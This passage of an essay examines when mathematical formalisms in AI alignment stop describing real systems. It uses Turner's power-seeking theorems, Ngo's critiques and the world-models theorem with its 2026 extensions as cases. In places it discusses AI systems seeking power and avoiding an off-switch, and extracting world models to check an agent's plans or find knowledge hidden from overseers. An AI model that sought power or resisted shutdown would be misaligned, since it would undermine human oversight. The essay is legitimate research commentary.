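By 2022 Turner had acted on part of the warning, when he and Tadepalli replaced optimality with retargetability. He later added an undated note to the reply in which he had disagreed with Ngo. In it, he called not listening "a serious error" that had made his work far less useful. In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, he wrote that the popular idea that reinforcement learning produces reward maximisers had led him to misdirect thousands of hours into proving power-seeking theorems.

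He still likes the mathematics of retargetability and thinks the theorems have interesting implications. But he now applies them to the goals that a system uses internally when it plans, rather than the reward function its designers wrote. This interpretation is more plausible than the old one, but it covers only systems that plan using reasonably coherent internal goals, and researchers would have to examine trained networks to find out which ones do.

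This is the clearest success among the warnings considered here. Ngo identified a particular idealization, explained how it misled people, and convinced Turner, who had the most reason to resist. Still, no single experiment settled the dispute, and some researchers still take seriously the assumption that Turner abandoned. In *Richard Ngo's Shortform*, a page of short posts and replies, Ngo argued that trained systems would find reward a hard goal to learn because it is abstract and far removed from what they observe. Ajeya Cotra thought there was roughly a 50% chance that they would come to care about some version of reward, and Paul Christiano didn't find Ngo's argument very convincing. A capable system that did care about reward would be more like the agents in the theorems.

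Ngo's warning was also about the formalism, not its conclusion. His later paper, *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, argues that trained systems may well seek power. Others argue that instrumental convergence describes economies, games and biology well, and that current AI systems show little of it because they aren't yet powerful enough. If they are right, instrumental convergence is true even though Turner's theorems were a poor argument for it.

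The same page records a later disagreement between the two men about a different warning sign. Turner had helped to develop *shard theory*, which holds that a trained agent's values consist of many pieces, or shards, that become active in different situations. Ngo complained that it was "not a theory, or even a hypothesis", and that it mostly redescribed the common view that neural networks are sets of heuristics. Turner replied in March 2024 that this missed his interest in how simple heuristics combine into intelligence. But he also said that theoretical progress now seemed less important to him, partly because he hadn't yet checked some of his basic suspicions about real systems. This lack of testing was a real problem, and he addressed it with experiments. He later found some evidence for his suspicions in a network trained to solve mazes, and decided to "just get results empirically".

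### A critic who changed his mind

Ngo had made a much broader criticism in September 2018, in his essay *Realism about rationality*. He described a cluster of beliefs that he thought were common among people interested in agent foundations. They included that a simple but powerful theory can describe intelligence in general, that there is an ideal decision theory, and that a given body of evidence fixes one correct degree of confidence, even for a reasoner with limited computing power.

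Ngo suspected that intelligence was more like evolutionary fitness than momentum. Momentum is exact, and physicists can calculate it from a few measurements. Fitness is also a useful concept, but it depends on so many details of an organism and its surroundings that no short formula captures it. If intelligence is similar, a theorist could refine definitions for decades without getting anything as useful as mechanics.

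Some readers objected that the essay misdescribed its opponents. A researcher can think that current theories of agency are confused and that better ones are possible, without expecting them to be as exact as physics. Issa Rice and David Manheim later found the same problem in other criticisms of MIRI. Even if the essay was right about how messy intelligence is, it could still be a poor reason to stop the research.

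Ngo has since said that he holds something close to the view he criticised. He now thinks the principles of agency are the same at every scale, and in 2025 he published an essay looking for a theory that would apply at all scales. A version of this idea appears in his complaint about shard theory, where he wanted researchers to study how simple heuristics combine into larger "subagents" that become more goal-directed at each level. He has also put some money into related work. In *ricraz's Shortform*, named after his forum username, he says he has become more doubtful about funding conferences in general, but less so about those on agent foundations.

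Ngo has only partly reversed his position. He still thinks that Bayesian rationalism, roughly the practice of treating every belief as a probability to update on evidence, is a bad way to think about complicated questions. He argues that there is no privileged way to combine a group's opinions into one number, and that an individual's probabilities are likewise a lossy summary of several conflicting models. He therefore still rejects one of the beliefs on his 2018 list. He seems to have changed his mind about whether a general theory of agents is possible, but he remains sceptical of the theory that many of his opponents already had.

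The 2018 essay's author later disowned it, but his change of opinion doesn't show that the warning was a false alarm, and nobody has produced the theory he doubted. Turner's concession calls for the same caution, since it also reports what he came to believe. It is somewhat stronger evidence, because it concerned a specific mismatch that anyone can check by comparing the theorems with the way engineers train networks.

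### The scorecard

| Judgement | Sign it rested on | What has happened | Score in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ngo, 2018: intelligence probably has no simple general theory | None of the four directly, but a doubt about the target | Nobody has found such a theory, and Ngo now thinks one is possible | Open |
| Advisers, 2016: real AI systems won't reason by proof, so won't meet the Löbian obstacle | The problem exists only in the model | Leading systems don't act on proofs | Right about the systems, open on trusting successors |
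| Outside expert, 2016: the delays paper won't lead to significant work | Results too unrealistic to translate | It helped lead to logical induction | False alarm about theory |
| Outside expert, 2016: work following the HOL paper is likely to be valuable | No serious warning | The method hasn't become a standard safety tool | Probably a miss |
| Dewey, 2017: 10% chance that mature agent foundations helps significantly | No use on real systems | The work hasn't matured | Can't be scored yet |
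| Ngo, around 2020: studying optimal policies misleads | Failed translation | Turner agreed and dropped the assumption | Right about the formalism, open on power-seeking |

Six rows are too few to calculate a meaningful success rate, especially since several come from the same small group of people. Most theories also fail, so a warning can easily be right by chance. If 80% of alignment formalisms never came to describe real systems, a critic who condemned every formalism without reading it would be right 80% of the time, and would get three out of three right about half the time. Showing that a sign predicts failure would require comparing formalisms that have it with formalisms that don't, which nobody seems to have done.

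The recorded cases aren't a fair sample, either. People know about Ngo's warning because Turner publicly said that he should have listened. A theorist who quietly moves to another topic leaves no such record, and critics seldom mention the promising work they dismissed. Failures that nobody warned about are especially hard to find, because there may be no dated judgement to assess.

Hindsight distorts the cases that survive. Ngo's argument looks obvious once you know how Turner's story ended, but Turner's defence was reasonable at the time, and scientists do often begin with an easier version of a problem. Soares's predictions are valuable because he couldn't revise them afterwards. Without them, he might have come to believe he had expected a reviewer to find errors in a rough draft.

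Several of the warnings were also forecasts about which kind of AI people would build. One of the advisers said that the HOL paper could be relevant if future systems reasoned through rules and theorem proving. If AI research had gone that way, the paper might have become important with its mathematics unchanged, and the warning would now count as a false alarm. Dewey said that much of his remaining hope for agent foundations came from the possibility that advanced AI would look very different from the systems of 2017. Ngo's warning to Turner relied less on such a forecast, because the neural networks he compared with the theorems already existed.

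## Weighing the signs and deciding what to do

Nobody has compared how often the four warning signs appear in sound and unsound formalisms, but a researcher or funder who finds one still has to decide what to do. Rough guesses are enough to show how much weight to give a sign. The rates below are invented for illustration.

### How far a sign should move a judgement

Suppose a funder thinks there is a 50% chance that a young formalism has stopped describing real systems, and then learns that it has no empirical test. The funder guesses that 90% of formalisms that have stopped describing real systems lack a test, and that 60% of sound young ones do too. Given 100 formalisms of each kind, 90 of the first and 60 of the second would lack a test. Of those 150, 90 have stopped describing real systems, so the funder should raise the estimate from 50% to 60%.

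That change is small, even though nine out of ten failures show the sign, because most sound young formalisms show it too. The size of the change depends on the ratio of the two rates, here 90 to 60, or 1.5. Each independent sign multiplies the odds by its own ratio, but a sign that only repeats an earlier one doesn't change them. A second independent sign of the same strength makes the odds 2.25 to 1, a probability of about 69%. If all four signs were independent and equally strong, the probability would reach about 84%.

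On the same guesses, passing a check is more informative than failing one. Only 10% of the formalisms that have lost contact with real systems have a test, against 40% of the sound ones, so a funder who finds a test should lower the probability that the formalism has lost contact from 50% to 20%. This is a good reason to carry out all four checks even if the formalism fails one.

The rates depend on the formalism's age. Theorists need time to work out what their definitions imply, so a missing test is normal in the first few years. If only 20% of sound formalisms still lack a test after ten years, a missing test at that age raises a 50% prior to 82%.

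How much a warning sign counts also depends on what the formalism is for. A formalism meant to predict behaviour should have a test fairly early. One meant for deconfusion may never have one, as with Cantor's theory of infinite sets. If 95% of failed deconfusion projects lack a test and 90% of successful ones do too, then lacking a test raises the probability of failure only from 50% to 51%. It would be more useful to check whether people who adopt the definitions stop contradicting themselves.

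### Why the signs overlap

The four signs are unlikely to be independent. Until someone translates a theorem into a claim about real systems, nobody can work out which observation would test it. Without observations, theorists learn about mistakes only from counterexamples inside the formalism, so they patch the model in response to those, some of which will be artifacts of the formalism.

All four signs are also more common when nobody has built the target system. In that case they partly reflect how far off the system is, so sound formalisms can show them too.

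Suppose the funder already knows that a formalism's results can't be translated, and has raised the estimated chance that it has failed to 60%. Among formalisms with that fault, perhaps 98% of the failed ones and 95% of the sound ones also lack a test. Learning that this one lacks a test should then raise the estimate to about 61%, not 69%.

Before counting another sign, it helps to ask whether you would have predicted it from the ones you already have. Dreamland, for example, can be described as a failed translation or as an artifact of how the modeller divided the states, but both descriptions refer to the same fault, so it should count once. If engineers tried to use the same theorems and failed, that would be much closer to independent evidence.

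### A recent theorem about world models

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) is a good subject for a complete assessment because several other researchers have already extended or criticised its result. The paper proves that if an agent is good enough at a wide range of multi-step goals, people can reconstruct how its environment works from its choices alone. Richens and colleagues hope this will help with safety, because some proposals for verifying an AI system's plans, including the one in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, need an accurate model of the system's environment.

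The environment is a Markov decision process without rewards. It has a finite number of states, its probabilities never change, and the agent can see the state and get from any state to any other. A goal is either a list of sub-goals to achieve in order, such as "reach the kitchen, then switch on the dishwasher", or a choice between several such lists. The goal's *depth*, n, is the number of sub-goals in its longest list. The agent always makes the same choice in the same circumstances.

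The theorem also assumes that the agent has a *failure rate*, δ, that holds for every goal up to depth n. If the best possible policy achieves a goal 80% of the time, an agent with a failure rate of 0.1 must achieve it at least 72% of the time. Let P be the probability that a particular action in a particular state leads to a particular next state. An observer can then estimate P from the agent's choices, with an error of at most

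√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The proof treats the agent's choices as bets. Suppose a robot knows how often a sticky door opens when it pushes, and an examiner wants to learn that rate. The examiner lets the robot choose between two goals: in ten pushes, have the door open at most r times, or have it open more than r times. The robot must commit to one with its first move, by turning left or right.

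If the door opens 70% of the time, "more than 6" is the better bet when r is 6, with a 65% chance of success. When r is 7, "at most 7" is better, with a 62% chance. A perfect robot therefore switches from "more than" to "at most" between 6 and 7, and the examiner can infer that the door opens between about 64% and 74% of the time. More pushes would give a narrower range.

With a failure rate of 0.1 and a door that opens half the time, the error is at most about 0.075 at depth 101 and 0.024 at depth 1,001. The bound is much less useful for rare events, which is a serious limitation for someone checking a plan for rare disasters. At depth 101, the estimate for something that happens one time in a thousand could be wrong by nearly five times its true probability. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that an imperfect agent may not have to learn such events at all.

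They also proved that an agent can be optimal for goals that concern only the next step without revealing anything about the size of the probabilities, because it only needs to know which action is most likely to work.

Richens and colleagues generated a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, and trained agents on records of random behaviour. Agents trained on longer records could handle deeper goals. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so its worst-case failure rate was 100% and the theorem set no limit on the extraction error. The extraction still worked fairly well, and its average error fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents learned to handle deeper goals, the same rate as in the theorem.

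### Applying the four checks

The first term to translate in the theorem is "world model". *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that researchers use the term for many things, including learned simulators and video generators, and that even a policy for choosing actions can count as containing a world model. In the theorem, a world model is a table of transition probabilities that an observer can work out from the agent's policy. Richens and colleagues state that they have not shown that the agent uses such a table to plan. A huge list of the right move for every goal would satisfy the theorem without making any predictions.

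"General" has a demanding technical meaning too, and the result depends on it. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Information-theoretic analysis of world models in optimal reward maximizers*, considered an agent that is optimal for a single reward function. They assumed that an observer starts out treating all possible transition probabilities as equally likely. Seeing the agent's policy then gives the observer exactly n log m bits of information about the environment, where n is now the number of states and m the number of actions. With 20 states and 5 actions, that is about 46 bits, but describing the environment takes 1,900 independent probabilities. An agent can therefore be perfect at one task without containing anything close to a full world model. (Alex Altair, one of the three, is the theorist who had no definite claim to test in 2025.)

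The remaining difficulty is the number of states. An environment with 20 states and 5 actions has 2,000 transition probabilities, and the examiner has to offer a series of bets about each. A room with 100 light switches has about 10³⁰ states, counting only the positions of the switches.

The theorem therefore shows, roughly, that if an agent does nearly as well as possible on a wide range of long goals, in a small world it can see completely, its choices contain enough information to reconstruct how that world works. Richens and colleagues conclude more broadly that there is "no model-free path" to general agents, meaning none that avoids learning a world model. This is fair if it means that an agent can't become broadly competent without absorbing a lot of information about its environment. It doesn't follow that engineers should build an explicit model into the agent, because an agent trained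 without one also counts as containing a world model if it succeeds.

The theorem holds up better under redescription than the power-seeking theorems do. If the modeller starts recording whether a lamp is on, the number of states doubles, and the agent must also be good at goals about the lamp to meet the theorem's conditions. A robot that ignores lamps no longer meets them, but the conclusion is unchanged for any robot that does. The theorem has no figure, like the three-in-four chance of avoiding the off-switch, that changes just because the modeller has drawn a finer distinction.

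The next check is whether the problem exists outside the model. The basic question passes, since researchers have reported signs of implicit world models inside networks that nobody designed to have one. An extension of the theorem passes less clearly. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) proves that a version of the result holds even if the agent chooses partly at random and can't see the state of the environment.

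The result holds even when every state looks the same to the agent. After choosing its bet, the agent can move at random, and because it has no deadline, it will eventually have pushed the door ten times. It succeeds if the door opens the right number of times, whether or not it ever finds out. Cifuentes acknowledges the "weirdness" of this and warns that a penalty for taking too long might make the result false. The result does fail in some environments if the goals concern what the agent observes rather than the hidden state.

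*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) studies goals scored on what the agent observes. Different hidden mechanisms can produce the same observations, so an agent can do well without its choices revealing the transition probabilities. It still needs some memory that distinguishes histories with different likely futures. Nayebi and Cifuentes reach seemingly opposite conclusions because Cifuentes scores the agent on hidden facts and Nayebi scores it on observations. The claim about transition probabilities in a hidden world therefore results largely from how the goals are phrased, unlike the original claim about a fully visible world.

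Two more papers matter for the record of patches. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) objected in *World Models in Pieces* to the assumption of a single failure rate for every goal. *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues, 2026), which Richens co-authored, weakened the conclusion to a partial world model that covers only the actions that matter for the agent's goals.

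| Month in 2026 | Change | What it gained | What it cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Allow random choices and hidden states | Covers many more kinds of agent | Relies on goals that the agent can achieve without knowing it |
| February | Require only a partial model | Applies to goals stated in ordinary language | No guarantee about the rest of the environment |
| March | Limit the average failure rate, not the worst | Covers agents that fail completely at some goals | The error is small only on average |
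| June | Judge each transition separately | A much tighter limit on the error | The examiner must already know roughly what the answer is |

The change made in March is the most encouraging because it explains an earlier observation as well as repairing the mathematics. In the 2025 experiment, the extraction worked even though the agents failed completely at some goals, which the original theorem couldn't explain. Nayebi proved that a low average failure rate is enough for extraction in a fully visible environment, with an average error that includes a term shrinking in proportion to 1/√n.

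The objection from Lu and colleagues limits what the original theorem implies as goals get deeper. They proved that any imperfect agent that decides by looking only at the goal and the present state will exceed any fixed failure rate below 100% once the goals are deep enough, roughly because small errors accumulate. An agent that is 99% as likely as the best possible one to complete each sub-goal is only 37% as likely to complete 100 in a row, and 5% as likely to complete 300. Richens and colleagues had written that, for any failure rate below 100%, the extracted model becomes arbitrarily accurate if the goals are deep enough. That requires the failure rate to stay fixed as the goals get deeper, which is impossible for these agents. The objection doesn't affect the theorem at any particular depth.

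Lu and colleagues instead propose certifying transitions one at a time. In one comparison at depth 100, their limit on the error was 0.67 percentage points, compared with 5.31 for the earlier theorem. But to decide which transitions to certify, an examiner needs the true probability or a good estimate of it, perhaps from a simulator. An examiner can therefore use this method to check whether an agent knows something that people already know, whereas Richens and colleagues had hoped to extract models of environments that agents understand better than people do.

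The last warning sign to check for is the lack of an empirical test. No observation could refute the theorem itself, but an observation could show that capable agents don't meet its conditions closely enough for the extraction to work. The 2025 experiment tested this and could have failed, but it was very small.

The later experiments add less evidence than they seem to. Lu and colleagues tested agents in a 20-state grid and a 625-state maze. In the maze, an agent found a key and unlocked a door when both were at certified transitions, but often went round in circles when its task depended on uncertified ones. However, the agents planned using their own records of how often each transition occurred, so they had a world model from the start. The experiments therefore test the extraction procedure, not whether an agent without a built-in model will acquire one. Khetarpal and colleagues used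 language models to help plan tabletop robot tasks, and found that partial models made the search more efficient and earned more reward than full ones. This shows that partial models are useful, but not that every successful agent contains one.

A better test would use an agent trained without an explicit model, in a game whose probabilities researchers know. They would estimate those probabilities from the agent's choices and check whether the estimates were more accurate than a crude guess, such as treating every outcome as equally likely. If the agent reached goals that take many steps but the estimates were no more accurate than the crude guess, the theorem would be of little use for auditing agents like it.

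The formalism shows one clear warning sign, a loose translation of its best-known claim, but its record of patches is fairly good. If these two pieces of evidence are independent and have the illustrative rates given earlier, a 50% prior that the formalism has stopped describing real systems falls to about 27%. It probably still describes something real. It has already helped clarify what broad competence implies, but it needs tests on bigger agents before it is used to predict what large AI systems contain, and it cannot yet be used to guarantee that a plan is safe.

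### Choosing a response

A warning sign is more useful for deciding what to do next than for deciding whether to give up. Different signs have different remedies.

| What the check found | What to try |
|---|---|
| The theorem supports a weaker sentence than the one people cite | Narrow the claim |
| Nobody can say what the formal terms stand for | Return to informal work, then start from at least three uses |
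| The problem disappears after a harmless change to the model | Build several toy models that conflict |
| Each patch fixes only the latest counterexample | Imagine that the formalism has failed, and look for where |
| A rival definition fits the arguments equally well | Check whether people can read the concept back out of the mathematics |
| A test is possible, but nobody has run it | Fix a test and a date in advance |
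| The test failed, and the explanation predicts nothing new | Stop |

Narrowing the claim is the easiest response because the mathematics doesn't change. For world models, it means writing "the agent's choices reveal the transition probabilities" instead of "the agent has a world model", and stating the conditions under which this holds. Engineers can rely on the narrower claim, though it attracts less attention.

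Returning to informal work is harder for people who trained as mathematicians, as Adam Shimi found when he made the mistake of studying his own hurried definition. He passes on a habit of Scott Garrabrant, one of the inventors of logical induction, who deliberately leaves a problem vague until it's clear how to formalize it. Meanwhile, a researcher can collect examples of what the concept should and shouldn't include. The list will also be useful later because the researcher didn't choose the examples to suit a particular formula.

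John Wentworth suggests formalising a concept for one practical use at a time, then looking for a definition that covers all the uses. He compares this to finding a point on a map by taking bearings from several places. He doesn't generally expect a good result from fewer than three uses. For "world model", the uses might be to predict what an agent will do, to check whether its plan is safe, and to find out whether it knows something its overseers don't.

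To predict the agent's behaviour, you need the model it acts on, including its mistakes, while to check its plan, you need the true probabilities. To find hidden knowledge, you have to compare what the agent believes with what people believe. The 2025 theorem is about the true probabilities, but Richens and colleagues point out that they can recover the agent's beliefs instead if they assume that it acts almost optimally according to those beliefs. Someone who had started with only one of these three uses might not have noticed that there were two definitions to choose between.

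Shimi recommends building toy models that contradict each other, because a researcher who has two can't simply adopt the more convenient one. In the work on hidden states, for example, Cifuentes's model implies that a capable agent must reveal the transition probabilities, while Nayebi's implies that it need not. Comparing them shows that the answer depends on whether the goals refer to hidden facts, which is easy to overlook in either model alone.

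Shimi also suggests a *pre-mortem*, in which you assume that the formalism has failed and try to explain how. He applied it to his own definition of goal-directedness by looking for cases where a goal and its opposite had very close scores. For world models, you might assume that an extracted model is badly wrong. One possible explanation comes from Lu and colleagues, who proved that if an agent is bad at a set of goals, you can always construct a false world in which the same behaviour would be good. For example, if a robot never enters the kitchen, you can't tell from its behaviour alone whether it believes the door is locked or just plans badly.

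Theorists normally start with a concept and write down a formula that seems to fit. Alexander Turner, crediting the AI researcher Andrew Critch, proposes then checking the reverse by removing all the suggestive names and showing the formula to someone who knows the concept, to see whether they recognise it.

Turner illustrates this with a definition of information under which you gain information about a hypothesis when your confidence in it goes up. That fits most everyday cases, such as being told a friend's address. But an astronomer who was 99% sure of Newton's theory, and fell to 60% after seeing Mercury's orbit, would have lost information by this definition. A reader who saw only the formula would call it "growing more confident". Like Wentworth, Turner wants the required properties to fit only one formula, so that critics can argue about a particular property instead of the whole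 definition.

The best answer to "not yet" is to fix a test and a date in advance. The date should depend on the job and the age of the work, and the plan should state what will happen if the test fails. For world models, the plan might be to extract the probabilities of a game with at least 10,000 states by the end of 2027, with less than half the error of the crude guess. If this failed, the researchers would stop recommending the method for audits, though they could still study the theorem for other reasons.

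A funder should stop funding the work when the formalism has failed a fair test and the explanation for the failure leads to no new prediction, or when a mature programme's theorists can't say what a finished theory would rule out. One or two warning signs in a young formalism are not enough. Even if two independent signs have made the funder 69% confident that the work is unsound, there is still nearly one chance in three that it is sound. If another year would cost $200,000 and settle the question, it is worth paying for when a sound theory would be worth more than about $650,000, unless the money would do more good elsewhere.

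Stopping too early can also mean losing more than the theory. In 2016, reviewers dismissed MIRI's work on logical uncertainty only months before it led to logical induction. When a group breaks up, its unwritten knowledge of what went wrong usually disappears too. Shimi describes abandoning an argument without being able to state exactly why it had failed, so nobody else could learn from it. A researcher who stops should at least publish the definition, the case that broke it and the assumption responsible. Someone else can then resume the work if a new system or idea removes the obstacle.

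### When proofs are cheap

AI systems now prove hard theorems with little human effort, so a steady supply of new theorems is weaker evidence than it used to be that a research programme is healthy. Proving a hard result about a new definition used to take a skilled person months, and few people would spend that long on a definition they thought was pointless.

Suppose that 60% of sound research programmes once produced a hard theorem in a given year, compared with 30% of programmes whose models had stopped describing real systems. A new theorem would then have raised the chance that a programme was sound from 50% to 67%. If AI systems raise those rates to 95% and 90%, a new theorem raises the chance only to 51%. The theorem may be as deep as before, but it is weaker evidence because unsound programmes would produce one almost as often as sound ones.

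Faster mathematics doesn't automatically lead to faster progress on things people can measure. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Q* (August 2026) that the pace of mathematical discovery had clearly changed. But it found no comparable change in records of algorithmic efficiency for any of seven problems, including chess engines, file compression and training a small language model. These problems aren't about alignment, and records can lag behind what people are able to do, so this is only a mild warning against judging a field by its output of theorems.

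Several mathematicians have argued that proof was never the most important part of their work. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, David Bessis recalls that he knew one of his theorems was true as soon as he thought of it, and that proving it would be straightforward, though writing out every detail would have taken hundreds of pages. The hard part was sensing that such a theorem should exist and finding concepts that made it easy to state, and once the definitions were right, the rest more or less followed.

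In *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, Collas (2026) calls understanding the product of mathematics, and theorems and proofs its residue. Harris (2026), in *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI*, also says the field's main goal is to expand human understanding. He co-authored a declaration meant to preserve the field's autonomy, and reports a worry among mathematicians that publicity about AI results misrepresents the purpose of mathematics.

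In pure mathematics, a definition can be good because it makes other mathematics easier to understand. In alignment theory, a definition of an agent or a goal also has to fit systems outside the mathematics, and a proof can't establish that it does. A proof assistant would have caught the errors that a reviewer found in one of MIRI's papers in 2016, because it checks whether a theorem follows from its definitions. But it can't check whether the thing defined as an "agent" resembles anything that engineers build.

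The theorem about world models shows how a valid proof can mislead. It implies that if an agent keeps its failure rate below 50% on goals of every depth, an observer can recover the transition probabilities exactly. But Lu and colleagues' result means that no imperfect agent that looks only at the goal and the present state meets this condition, so the statement is vacuously true for such agents. A proof assistant could still verify it, and it could still sound like good news about imperfect agents.

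Checking whether a definition still fits real systems is becoming the scarce part of the work. A reviewer can ask the author of a new theorem for at least one system that meets all its assumptions, preferably one that somebody has trained. Before anyone looks for a proof, the author can write down which cases the definition should include and exclude. Someone outside the project can also read the formula with the descriptive names removed and say what they think it describes. These checks are quick compared with the months a proof used to take.

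Most of the remedies also become easier when AI systems can produce proofs quickly. A researcher who once had time to study a single definition can now ask an AI system to work out the consequences of ten, find out which assumptions a theorem needs, and search for counterexamples to each definition. Conflicting toy models and pre-mortems then take much less work, but so do patches. If an AI system can repair a definition within an hour of every new counterexample, a long series of repairs is little evidence about the formalism, and it is harder to blame a missing test on a lack of time for the mathematics.
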